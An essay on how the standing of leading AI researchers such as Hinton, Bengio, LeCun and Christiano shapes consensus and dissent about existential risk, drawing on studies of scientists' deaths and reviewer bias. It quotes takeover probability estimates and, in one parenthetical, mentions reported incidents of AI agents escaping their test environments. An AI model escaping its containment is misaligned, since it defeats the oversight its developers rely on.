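# How the authority of leading researchers shapes consensus and dissent on AI risk

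## Who the leading voices are and why their authority matters

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning. Deep learning trains layered networks of many simple computing units on large amounts of data, and today's AI systems grew out of the three researchers' work. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could be catastrophic for humanity, but LeCun disagrees. They have argued about this publicly since at least 2023, when VentureBeat covered a social media dispute in which Hinton and Bengio opposed LeCun and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team.

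Leading researchers disagree about existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. AI safety is the field that tries to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control of AI systems. AI alignment is the part of that field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. Many researchers have opinions on these subjects, but journalists and governments repeatedly turn to the same few, whose views may shape what everyone else comes to believe.

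### Three sources of authority

An eminent researcher, in the sense used here, is a scientist whose standing (prizes, citations, founding contributions) gives their opinions weight beyond the evidence they offer. The three laureates are the obvious cases. Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), ranks Bengio as the most cited scientist alive. In November 2026 Hinton saw "a significant chance" that AI would exterminate mankind and wanted its development slowed, as Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, reported for Channel 4 News. Bengio said on 16 September 2026 that humanity is "losing control" of AI and needs guardrails like those on nuclear arms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio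 warns* (2026). LeCun, in an interview published on 1 October 2026, was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. (The "zero concerns" in the headline of that interview, by Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, referred in the conversation itself to recent incidents of AI agents escaping their test environments.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano owe their influence to a smaller audience, the people who work on alignment. Yudkowsky made his name by writing about the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in every capacity, long before most machine learning researchers took an interest. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.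 On 16 September 2026, a year after his book with Nate Soares came out, Yudkowsky stood by that position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers. On 9 November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that his estimate was "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible.

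The heads of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, have a different kind of authority because they see systems that outsiders cannot and can act on what they believe. In November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that a pause in AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" but that developers must slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI called for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", and Amodei announced the same day that Anthropic was delaying work on its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for "urgent action" before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the whole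 range of mental work (TechRadar, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*).

Executives also have something to sell, and sceptics discount their warnings for that reason, though their arguments sometimes conflict. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer at Berkeley and at Inria in Paris, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that calls to slow down are "theater" that shields the companies from criticism. LeCun thinks the same warnings damage the industry and calls them the worst marketing campaign imaginable. If he is right about the damage, self-interest explains the warnings less well than Jordan supposes.

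In practice people hold more than one kind of authority, and they lend it to others. Christiano gave his Toronto talks as part of the Hinton Lectures. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* advertised the series with Hinton as host and "Nobel laureate" beside his name. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, then introduced both men as "AI pioneers". Christiano had also just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *The Problem* is the work of people who argue from first principles and have mostly worked outside academic machine learning, yet its first section opens by noting that Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living AI scientists by its count, all signed a public statement on extinction risk.

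### Why there is so much room for authority

Researchers' reputations matter in judging existential risk from AI because nobody can check their estimates the way anyone can check a predicted eclipse. The feared event has not happened, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and eminent people's estimates differ widely. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, collects a number of them. Bengio gave about 20 percent in 2023. Hinton gave a personal estimate of more than 50 percent in 2024, although *The Problem* also quotes him saying he would give governments a figure of 10 percent over twenty years. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave more than 80 percent in 2023, up from about 20 percent two years earlier. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that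 he doubted anybody had a good estimate. All of them agree that the danger is serious and signed the same statement on extinction risk, so the collection leaves out LeCun and anyone else who thinks the chance is negligible.

In 2023, Christiano estimated a 20 percent probability that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI, and a 46 percent probability that humanity has irreversibly spoiled its future by then. The 50 percent estimate from 2026 is for a takeover within three calendar years if development proceeds at full speed. Because these figures refer to different events, the difference between them cannot be read as a change of mind.

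Forecasts of this kind are also very hard to score. If a weather forecaster says "30 percent chance of rain" on a thousand days, we can check whether it rained on about three hundred of them. Suppose someone now gives equal credence to Christiano's 50 percent estimate and to LeCun's view, read as a probability near zero. If the labs press on at full speed and no takeover has happened by November 2029, Christiano's view will have given that outcome a probability of one half and LeCun's about one, so the odds should move from even to two to one in LeCun's favour. That is a modest shift after three years. If a takeover does happen, it will settle the argument too late for anyone to use the result.

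A warning can also be hard to test, because people may heed it and prevent the predicted harm. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book objects to single probabilities for a similar reason, since a person may give a high one because they think the world cannot prevent catastrophe, or because they think it can but won't. If governments restrain AI and nothing terrible follows, both those who called for restraint and those who thought it unnecessary will be able to claim they were right.

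### Whether the pioneers are experts on risk

People who cannot check a claim for themselves commonly defer to someone else, adopting that person's view because of who holds it rather than the reasons given. Kennedy gives the usual argument for deference in her interview with Hinton, asking "why wouldn't you listen to a man who's devoted his life" to the science of AI. Most people sensibly treat their doctors this way. But it is doubtful that skill at building a technology brings skill at predicting its effects on the world.

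*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* opens with a friend of the essayist who resisted the alignment community's arguments until Hinton spoke up, and then accepted them. The friend had some reason to defer to him. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have each worked on neural networks for thirty or forty years. They chose the approach when most AI researchers preferred symbolic AI, which programs explicit rules and logic, and they kept to it from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, when it produced little. Few of their contemporaries can claim to have made such a large, unpopular bet about AI and been right.

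The essayist counters that long experience puts the three level with other deep learning experts and behind the people who build the newest models. They may also have been right about neural networks partly for the wrong reason. They took them up because brains are made of neurons, but the networks probably succeed because they represent data in a rich, high-dimensional way. A reader replied that the pioneers' reasoning was fairly good, since they copied the brain because of what brains can do and got machines that could do a great deal. Like almost everyone else, they also failed to foresee how fast AI would advance in the few years before the essay. In the end, the essayist gives the pioneers more weight than most other sources, but any single expert less weight than in other fields, and judges that the friend's view shifted too far.

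Jordan is harsher, and his attack shows the limits of arguing about credentials. He says that Hinton has never created a company that offers real services. He also says Hinton believes that science has worked out how the brain functions and can copy it in silicon, after which the copies pool their learning and improve exponentially. "None of the steps in this argument is credible," Jordan says. But the essayist, citing a 2023 interview, gives a nearly opposite account of how Hinton came to worry. In that account, Hinton was working on a learning method inspired by the brain when he concluded that backpropagation, the standard and not very brain-like way of training neural networks, would work better. Whether that is a good reason for alarm is debatable, but the answer doesn't depend on whether Hinton has founded a company. Jordan is also a leading scientist, so readers who want to defer to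 an expert must first choose between him and Hinton.

That difficulty is clearest with the laureates. Their two-to-one split is weak evidence because their opinions were shaped by shared influences. LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group, and Bengio worked with LeCun at Bell Labs. This shared background also makes it unlikely that they disagree because one of them knows something about neural networks that the others do not. Their disagreement must come largely from other questions, such as how soon machines will surpass people and whether people will keep control of them, and a Turing Award is not evidence of expertise on those questions.

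It is better to ask what a given person is in a position to know. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, did this in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), which discusses Jacob Coxon, a young researcher whose resignation from Anthropic made news in September 2026. Marcus accepted Coxon as a witness to what people inside the labs believe, but rejected the prediction that humanity might be gone in five years. By that standard, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are strong witnesses on how neural networks learn and weaker ones on how governments, companies and future machines will behave.

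The alternative to deference is to form an opinion independently, without copying other people's views and the errors in them. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, has tried to do this in public. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) disclaims any expertise and works through the arguments, the usual replies and the replies to those. Even so, he admits that he finds it hard to separate his own thoughts from what he has read, and he took up the subject in earnest after another Fields medallist, Jacob Tsimerman, left mathematical research for AI safety. Independence comes in degrees. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) writes that the 42 mathematicians of the Royal Society who wrote to its president in September 2026 could see the danger "independently, and very clearly". They may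 well have reached their views without help from the AI companies, but an outsider cannot tell from a jointly signed letter how much they influenced one another.

### How eminence could speed or slow a change of view

Deference depends on what followers think, but eminent people also hold power over careers, which can lead to what sociologists of science call gatekeeping, the Matthew effect and entrenchment. Gatekeeping is control over who gets published, funded, hired or heard. An editor practises it, perhaps without meaning to, by sending a paper for review to the scientist whose theory it attacks. The Matthew effect is the tendency for people who are already recognised to get more credit than others for work of equal quality. The sociologist Robert K. Merton named it in 1968 after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who have. In one of his examples, a famous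 scientist and an unknown one wrote a paper together, and readers remember to credit only the famous one. Entrenchment occurs when a view keeps its hold on a field longer than the evidence warrants because powerful people hold it. For example, a theory may survive in textbooks after the experiments have gone against it because its founder's former students write the textbooks.

These mechanisms support two rival hypotheses about AI risk. The first is that eminent figures speed up a change of view. Critics used to object that few machine learning experts shared the alignment community's fears. Hinton and Bengio removed that objection by endorsing those fears, which gave colleagues who would have ignored Yudkowsky's arguments a reason to read them. The second hypothesis is that eminent figures slow change. Scientists with LeCun's standing could keep their colleagues from taking a real danger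 seriously. Now that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the labs have made alarm respectable, their prestige could also lead others to discount evidence that the danger is smaller than these figures think. Prominent people can even set back their own cause. Amodei (2026) complains in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top" of the debate in 2023 and 2024 and made a backlash inevitable.

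If eminent people hasten change, their colleagues' opinions should move soon after theirs, and further than the evidence alone would have moved them. If eminent people obstruct change, rival ideas should gain little support while those people are active and spread once they leave. Timing alone cannot show which hypothesis is right, because leaders and followers see the same events. Amodei (2026) first called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first reason he gave was how fast AI had advanced since about that summer. Any researcher who changed their mind that autumn could have done so for the same reason without having read him.

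## What happens to a field when its leading scientist dies

Max Planck, the physicist whose work began quantum theory, wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents "eventually die, and a new generation grows up that is familiar ...", not because they change their minds. Scholars call this Planck's principle, and the popular version is that science advances one funeral at a time. If Planck was right, a few powerful scientists can keep a mistaken view entrenched for as long as they keep working, including a mistaken view about AI risk.

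Anecdotes are easy to find on either side. Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* covers a study by researchers who say Einstein turned from disruptor to gatekeeper when quantum mechanics threatened his picture of the universe. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier replies that such people are exceptions. Joseph Priestley never gave up the old theory of combustion, but most chemists accepted Lavoisier's within a few years after he worked it out properly.

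In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond made an early attempt to measure whether older scientists are slower to accept a new theory. They studied when British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Most had accepted it by 1869, and among them, age in 1859 had no bearing on how quickly they did so. The few who had still not accepted it by then were almost ten years older on average than the rest. The theory had therefore won wide acceptance long before a generation could die off.

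Peter Messeri later found a stranger pattern among 96 North American earth scientists, whom he followed through the 1960s as their field came to accept that the continents move. The handful who adopted the idea by 1963, when most colleagues still thought it absurd, had been in the profession nineteen years longer on average than those who had not. Younger scientists took the lead only from 1966, after the evidence had turned in the theory's favour. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* (Sobchuk and Beheim, 2025) suggests that older scientists had secure jobs and could risk an unorthodox opinion. Hinton and Bengio fit this pattern fairly well, since both were long established when they began to warn about AI.

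None of this refutes Planck. Evolution and plate tectonics are theories that won acceptance, and a sample of such theories would leave out any good idea that eminent opponents managed to suppress. Younger scientists also seem more willing to work with new ideas, whatever they believe about them. Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen found this in biomedical papers, according to Diverse: Issues in Higher Education. How quickly individuals change their minds is also a separate question from how a leader's presence affects everyone else.

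### A natural experiment in the life sciences

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by the economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, studies the effect of a leader's presence by looking at what happened to research topics after a leader died. It uses deaths because they are hard to confuse with a response to the evidence, whereas a scientist may retire because a field is running out of promising questions, or change their mind because of a new result.

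The study began with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5 percent of the profession. They qualified through large grants, many citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants, which is what the study means by a "premature" death. Their median age at death was 61, and the oldest was 91. Among them, 185 died suddenly and 229 after a long illness.

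The economists then had to define the boundaries of each star's field without relying on who knew or cited whom, since a death might change those. They used PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers, which can list the papers closest in content to any given paper, based on the words in titles and abstracts and on keywords that professional indexers assign. For each star, they took the papers from the last five years of the star's life on which the star was last author, the position biologists reserve for the head of the laboratory. They treated the list of papers related to each of these as a subfield.

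These subfields are small. For example, PubMed returned 72 journal articles related to Ira Herskowitz's 1998 paper on how budding yeast forms spores. Herskowitz, a yeast biologist in San Francisco who died of cancer in 2003, was last author on twelve papers in his final five years, so he contributed twelve subfields. The 452 stars together had 3,076 subfields, and half of the pairs of subfields belonging to the same star have no paper in common.

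For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues matched each of a dead star's papers with papers from the same journal and year that had a similar number of co-authors and citations, and whose last author was a star of similar age who was still alive. One match for the paper on yeast spores was a study of hepatitis C by Alan Perelson, a biophysicist who had finished his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. Both papers came out in *Science* in 1998 and were among the most cited one percent of their year. The papers related to Perelson's study became a control subfield, with 2003 treated as the year its star died. There were 31,142 control subfields in all.

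Comparing the changes in these two groups is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that a subfield produces ten papers a year while its star is alive and nine afterwards, while the matched subfields fall from ten to eight over the same years. The matched subfields show that most topics of that age were fading anyway, and that the subfield would probably have produced eight papers a year if its star had lived. The death therefore raised its output by 12.5 percent. Real subfields behaved much like this. In both groups, output rose, peaked about two years before the real or imaginary death, and then declined.

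The equation makes the same comparison for all the subfields at once:

E[yᵢₜ] = exp(β₀ + β₁·Afterᵢₜ + β₂·Afterᵢₜ × Treatᵢ + f(Ageᵢₜ) + δₜ + γᵢ)

Here yᵢₜ is the number of papers in subfield i in year t. "After" switches from 0 to 1 in the year following the death, real or imaginary, and "Treat" is 1 only for subfields that actually lost their star. The term f(Age) accounts for a topic's natural rise and decline, δₜ for yearly growth in scientific publishing, and γᵢ for permanent features of a subfield, such as the cost of its equipment. β₁ captures changes common to both groups after that date, so β₂ measures the effect of the death. Because the model is exponential, a β₂ of 0.082 means that output is e^0.082, or about 1.09, times what it would have been.

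### Who moves in

That figure of 0.082 is the main result. After a star died, papers by people who had never written with the star rose by 8.6 percent compared with the control subfields, while papers by the star's collaborators fell by 20.7 percent. Neither figure includes the star's own papers. The working paper also reported the 8.6 percent rise, but the fall for collaborators was about 40 percent in the version summarised in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2016), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Grants followed the same pattern as papers.

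Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers in these subfields, so the large fall in their output reduces the total by about 2 percent, while the smaller rise in outsiders' output adds nearly 8 percent. The estimated net gain is 5.2 percent, but this is too imprecise to rule out no growth. The American Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019) puts the gain at around 7 percent and quotes Azoulay as saying, "It's not a revolution." The 8.6 percent increase in outsiders' output has a standard error of 0.029, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 3 to 15 percent. The increase is also modest in absolute terms, because outsiders published only a little over three papers a year in the average subfield, and 8.6 percent of that is one extra paper every three or four years.

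Azoulay and colleagues sorted the outsiders' additional papers by how often other scientists eventually cited them, compared with every biomedical paper published the same year.

| Eventual citations, among all papers of that year | Change in outsiders' papers after the death |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
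| Top 1 percent | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows, which cover papers below the 75th percentile, are indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all the growth came from work that later scientists found useful.

The new papers dealt with the subfield's central questions but used ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by 14 percent, while the number that did cite it didn't rise. Growth was also stronger among papers that didn't cite the dead star's work, and among those that drew on recent research. But a measure of disruption, based on whether later papers keep citing a paper's predecessors, gave no sign that the newcomers overturned what the field believed. On the charge of entrenchment, then, the study shows that eminent people affect which approaches a field tries, but not that they were keeping errors alive.

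Most of the newcomers had not worked with the star and came from other fields. Azoulay and colleagues calculated what share of each author's earlier papers fell inside the subfield, and found that the growth was concentrated among people who had published little or nothing in it, not among the star's existing rivals. Few of the newcomers were beginners, and most already had careers in another part of biology, whereas Planck expected a new generation to take over.

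The outsiders, who had careers elsewhere, did not publish more in total, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written on other topics. This is one reason it is hard to say whether science gained. In the abstract of the working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that star scientists hold on to their position "a bit too long". In the published version, they called the welfare implications ambiguous and noted that a leader's control may help a field at its beginning, when people need shared assumptions and methods to build on.

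Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. For older stars it was small and uncertain, which fits poorly with the idea of an elderly professor keeping outsiders out. However, the outsiders' growth was strongest where the star's own programme had been losing momentum in the years just before the death.

### Did the stars shut people out?

Gatekeeping through grant panels and journals probably explains little of this change. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on panels that judge applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, and only three more had edited journals. Excluding those six hardly changed the results. Consistent with this, *Is novel research worth doing?* reports that peer reviewers at 49 journals did not substantially disfavour the more novel papers.

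Azoulay and colleagues think instead that outsiders chose to stay away because challenging an eminent scientist seemed a poor use of their time. They point out that outsiders' output grew more after the death of a more eminent star. When they split the subfields at the median by the star's citations, outsiders' papers rose by 13 percent in the upper half and 4 percent in the lower. When they split them by the star's grant money, the increases were 18 percent and 1 percent. These differences are less certain than they look, because the gap is only about one and a half standard errors for citations and a little over two for grant money if the two halves are treated as independent samples.

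Outsiders may also be deterred for more than one reason. They might expect a hostile reception, or they might expect a brilliant scientist with a large laboratory to reach the answer first, which would not involve deference. Outsiders tend to ignore the star's work, which suggests that they had not just been waiting to pick up the star's unfinished projects, but we cannot tell from papers and citations what people feared before they decided not to enter a field.

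A star's collaborators could still keep outsiders out of the subfield after the star's death. To study this, Azoulay and colleagues looked only at the subfields of the more highly cited stars and divided them further by how close-knit the subfield was and how much power the surviving collaborators had. They had no usable records of editorial boards, so they counted the editorials each collaborator had written as a sign of who was an editor.

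| Feature on which the subfields were divided | Rise in outsiders' papers, lower half | Rise in outsiders' papers, upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the subfield's papers to one another | 22% | 7% |
| Share of citations that stay within the subfield | 17% | 10% |
| Tendency to write papers with the same circle of people | 14% | 7% |
| Editorials written by the star's collaborators | 16% | 9% |
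| Collaborators on NIH grant panels | 14% | −8% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH grants | 19% | 9% |

In every row, outsiders came in greater numbers where the subfield was looser and the collaborators weaker. The −8 percent is not statistically different from zero, and many of the other gaps, taken one at a time, could be due to chance. The gaps are also correlations, because nobody assigned subfields at random to be cliquish. An open-minded subfield might attract both looser collaborations and more newcomers. Still, the agreement across six rows makes a reasonable case that the people around an eminent scientist also matter, and that a circle of loyal colleagues can outlast its founder.

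### What collaborators lose

Fields are not necessarily better off without their stars, because a star's death also harms the people who worked with them. *Superstar Extinction*, an earlier study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008; final version 2010), measured this harm by tracking 5,267 pairings of a star with a co-author on a medical school faculty. It covered 112 stars who died suddenly at 67 or younger. The study counted each co-author's papers, giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals, and compared the results with those of similar scientists whose own eminent co-authors had lived.

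The co-authors' output fell by about 8 percent and did not recover. The loss took three or four years to show clearly, which is about the length of an NIH grant and longer than one would expect if grief were the cause. The fall is smaller than the 20.7 percent in the later study because *Superstar Extinction* counts everything a co-author published, whereas the later study counts only what collaborators published on the star's own topics. Some collaborators evidently moved on to other subjects.

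Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang concluded, with some caution, that a star's death hurt co-authors mainly because they lost a source of ideas, rather than the star's influence. If influence had mattered most, output should have fallen more among the star's former trainees and among co-authors of stars with connections to NIH panels, but the economists found no sign of either. Output fell most, by about 12 percent, among co-authors who worked on topics closest to the star's. The loss was larger when the star had been highly cited, but not when the star had been especially well funded. Co-authors whose names had appeared with the star's only in the middle of a long list of authors lost nothing.

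Both findings can be true of the same person. A great scientist supplies close colleagues with ideas and, without necessarily meaning to, makes the subject unattractive to outsiders. The overall effect on knowledge depends on whether the colleagues or the outsiders had better ideas, which varies from case to case.

### Canons that need no gatekeeper

A field can also become stuck when no single researcher dominates it. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 to see how a field changes as it produces more papers each year. They compared the ranking of a field's 50 most cited papers in one year with the ranking in the next. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order had not changed. The correlation was 0.25 in fields producing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in those producing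 100,000.

They offer two explanations. Readers with too much to read fall back on papers they already know, and authors cite those papers to show where their own work belongs. New ideas also arrive so quickly that they compete for attention before any has had time to spread. In small fields, papers that reached the most cited 0.1 percent typically took nine years, as readers gradually discovered them. In the largest fields, the few that reached it took less than a year, and papers almost never got there through gradual discovery.

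Artificial intelligence was among the ten largest subjects that Chu and Evans plotted, so their study is closer to the present topic than the evidence from yeast laboratories. They could not prove that size was the cause. Fields usually grow as they age, and an older field may have settled on its classics for good reasons. Size still mattered, however, after they accounted for the passage of time. Their data also stop in 2014, early in the rise of deep learning.

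Deep learning doesn't fit the argument of *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) well. A blog post on the study finds the argument plausible but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can test for itself, such as deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR. If a new way of training a network gives better results, a doubter can run it and see. Theoretical ideas, including claims about existential risk, can't be tested this way, so reputation is likely to count for more in arguments about AI risk than in arguments about how to build AI.

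### How much of this applies to AI

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields that organise research differently, and machine learning differs from biomedicine in most of the ways they mention. The scientists they studied depended largely on one public funder and published in journals, whereas companies fund much of machine learning research, and its researchers post papers publicly before a journal or conference has accepted them.

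Preprints may do little to open a field to outsiders. They take away an editor's power to keep a paper from appearing, but the stars in the life sciences hardly used that power. If outsiders stay away because they expect nobody to listen, being able to publish freely will not bring them in. Company money may matter more. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over a field when research needs expensive equipment, because somebody has to decide who may use it, and training a frontier model is among the most expensive kinds of research. In the tenth of their subfields that relied most on large clinical trials, the nearest thing in medicine to such projects, they found effects of similar size, though with too little data to be sure. They leave open whether their findings apply to research inside companies.

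The life-science subfields were also tiny, each with a star at its centre, whereas Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are prominent across machine learning. Because they disagree about the danger, a newcomer can find an eminent ally on either side, so none of them seems likely to scare outsiders away from the question as a single dominant figure might. The small AI alignment community is more like one of Azoulay's subfields, since it is close-knit and a few founders shaped its questions. That resemblance is a reason to look for the effect there, but not evidence that it exists.

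The biggest gap in this evidence is that the economists counted papers and grants, which don't measure opinions. Someone can work in a star's field while thinking the star is wrong, or stay out of it while agreeing with the star completely. Views about AI risk also spread through interviews, open letters and conversation as much as through papers. The life-science results therefore support the fairly narrow inference that eminent people in AI may influence which questions and methods outsiders take up. Showing whether they also influence what outsiders believe would require other evidence.

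### What a test in machine learning would need

A direct replication of the study in machine learning would include too few deaths. Over 29 years, about 3.5 percent of the elite life scientists died while active. If machine learning had 500 researchers of similar standing and the same death rate, about 17 would die over such a period. With 17 deaths instead of 452, the standard error on the main estimate would grow roughly fivefold, from 0.029 to about 0.15. Outsiders' papers would then have to increase by a third before anyone could distinguish the change from chance, so an effect of 8.6 percent would be too small to detect.

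Other departures are more common but less useful, because people choose them. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and became more prominent on the subject as a result. A researcher who leaves a university to start a company may do so because the field is booming. Sudden illness would be a better substitute, as would a company closing a whole laboratory for financial reasons unrelated to how promising the research was.

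Machine learning also has no equivalent of PubMed's professional indexers, so a researcher would have to define its subfields from the text of papers and preprints, and check that the boundaries did not depend on the star's own vocabulary. Azoulay and colleagues could identify authors only if they were on the faculty of an American medical school or held NIH grants. Leaving out industry was acceptable in their study, but in machine learning it would exclude many important researchers. Because companies also keep some results to themselves, a topic that had become secret would look abandoned.

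The method that Sobchuk and Beheim used on novels is more promising for studying opinions about risk. To explain why the topics of English-language fiction changed between 1850 and 1940, they separated three causes that Planck's principle does not distinguish: new writers arriving, old writers leaving, and writers changing their subject in mid-career. Across more than 23,000 books, arrivals and departures together explained more of the change than mid-career changes did, and arrivals had almost twice the effect of departures.

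The same sum works for beliefs. Let φ be the share of a group of researchers who think existential risk from AI is serious, and Δφ the change in that share between two surveys. Then

RΔφ = i(φ_I − φ) − e(φ_E − φ) + rδ

where R is the group's new size divided by its old size. The letters i, e and r are the numbers who arrive, leave and remain, each divided by the old size. φ_I and φ_E are the shares of worried people among those arriving and leaving, and δ is the change among those who remain.

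In an invented group of 100 researchers, 40 are worried about AI risk. Ten leave, 2 of them worried, and 20 arrive, 14 of them worried. Among the 90 who stay, the number worried rises by 9. The group now has 61 worried members out of 110, or 55 percent. The left side of the equation is 0.17, and on the right, arrivals contribute 0.06, departures 0.02 and changes of mind 0.09. On the strictest reading of Planck, nobody is ever converted, so that last number should be zero. Calculating it for a real group would require asking the same researchers the same question more than once. A large value would show that living scientists change their minds about AI risk, but not whether they were following Hinton, the evidence or each other.

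## How reputation affects which machine learning papers are accepted and read

Machine learning researchers usually come across new ideas through conference papers, preprints and social media, and an author's reputation could help an idea reach them through each of these. Research on this has measured how reviewers and readers respond to authors' names, so it can show whether well-known people find it easier to get published and read. It has not measured how reviewers and readers respond to views on AI risk, such as whether reviewers prefer alarming papers to reassuring ones.

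### How conferences choose papers

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which usually select papers once a year. Reviewers often bid for the papers they would like to read, and the organisers consider the bids when assigning papers. Each reviewer scores a batch of papers. A more senior researcher, often called an area chair, then weighs the reviews and decides or recommends whether to accept each paper. Places are limited, and authors can seldom revise a paper and resubmit it to the same conference.

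Many decisions to accept or reject a paper could go either way. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent a sample of papers to a second group of reviewers. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (Yim, Nadan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the results implied that repeating the review would have selected only 38 to 64 percent of the same papers, compared with 25 percent if the choice had been random. When a paper's merits are this uncertain, its author's name could easily decide whether it is accepted.

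In single-blind review, reviewers see the authors' names, but authors do not learn who reviewed their paper. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is. Most major AI conferences now use double-blind review, although some let authors post a preprint under their names before or during review.

### Showing reviewers the names

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, compared reviewing with and without authors' names on 500 papers submitted to a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups of 121 and showed the names to only one group. Nearly every paper had two reviewers from each group. They used the scores from the reviewers who could not see names to measure each paper's quality, then checked whether the other reviewers favoured certain authors more than this measure would predict.

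The odds that a reviewer gave a positive score were 1.63 times as high if the paper had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if it came from a top university and 2.10 times as high if it came from a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook). A famous author was one with at least three earlier papers at the same conference and at least 100 publications in all.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a factor of 1.63 would raise a 50 percent chance of a positive score to 62 percent. Most papers started below 50 percent. For a paper of average quality with none of the other features in the model, having a famous author raised the chance from about 14 to 21 percent. The true factor for fame could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.05 to 2.5. The experiment ended before the reviewers discussed the papers, so we do not know how many final decisions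 would have changed.

*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) raises a more basic objection by showing that this kind of analysis can detect bias where none exists. Suppose that famous authors write better papers on average and that reviewers ignore names. Reviewers often disagree, so two of them give only a rough measure of a paper's quality. Fame then carries some information about quality that the rough measure misses, and the statistical model wrongly counts this as favouritism. In simulations without any bias, the test could report bias half the time or more, when it should have done so at most 5 percent of the time. The paper did not try to establish whether this had happened in the real experiment.

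One way to isolate the effect of an author's reputation is to give reviewers the same paper and change only the name. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) did this in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both belonged to the research team and worked at the same institute. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper and received 534 reports. For the main comparison, the invitation named no author, so a name could not influence who agreed to review. Reviewers then received a manuscript that showed only Smith's name, only Inoua's, or neither.

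| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers who recommended rejection | Reviewers who recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the content more highly, including whether the data supported the conclusions. In a separate comparison, 39 percent of those who replied agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, compared with 31 percent when it named no author. The study is the clearest evidence that a name can change how experts judge the same work. But it used one finance paper and an extreme contrast between two authors, so the size of the effect may not carry over to machine learning.

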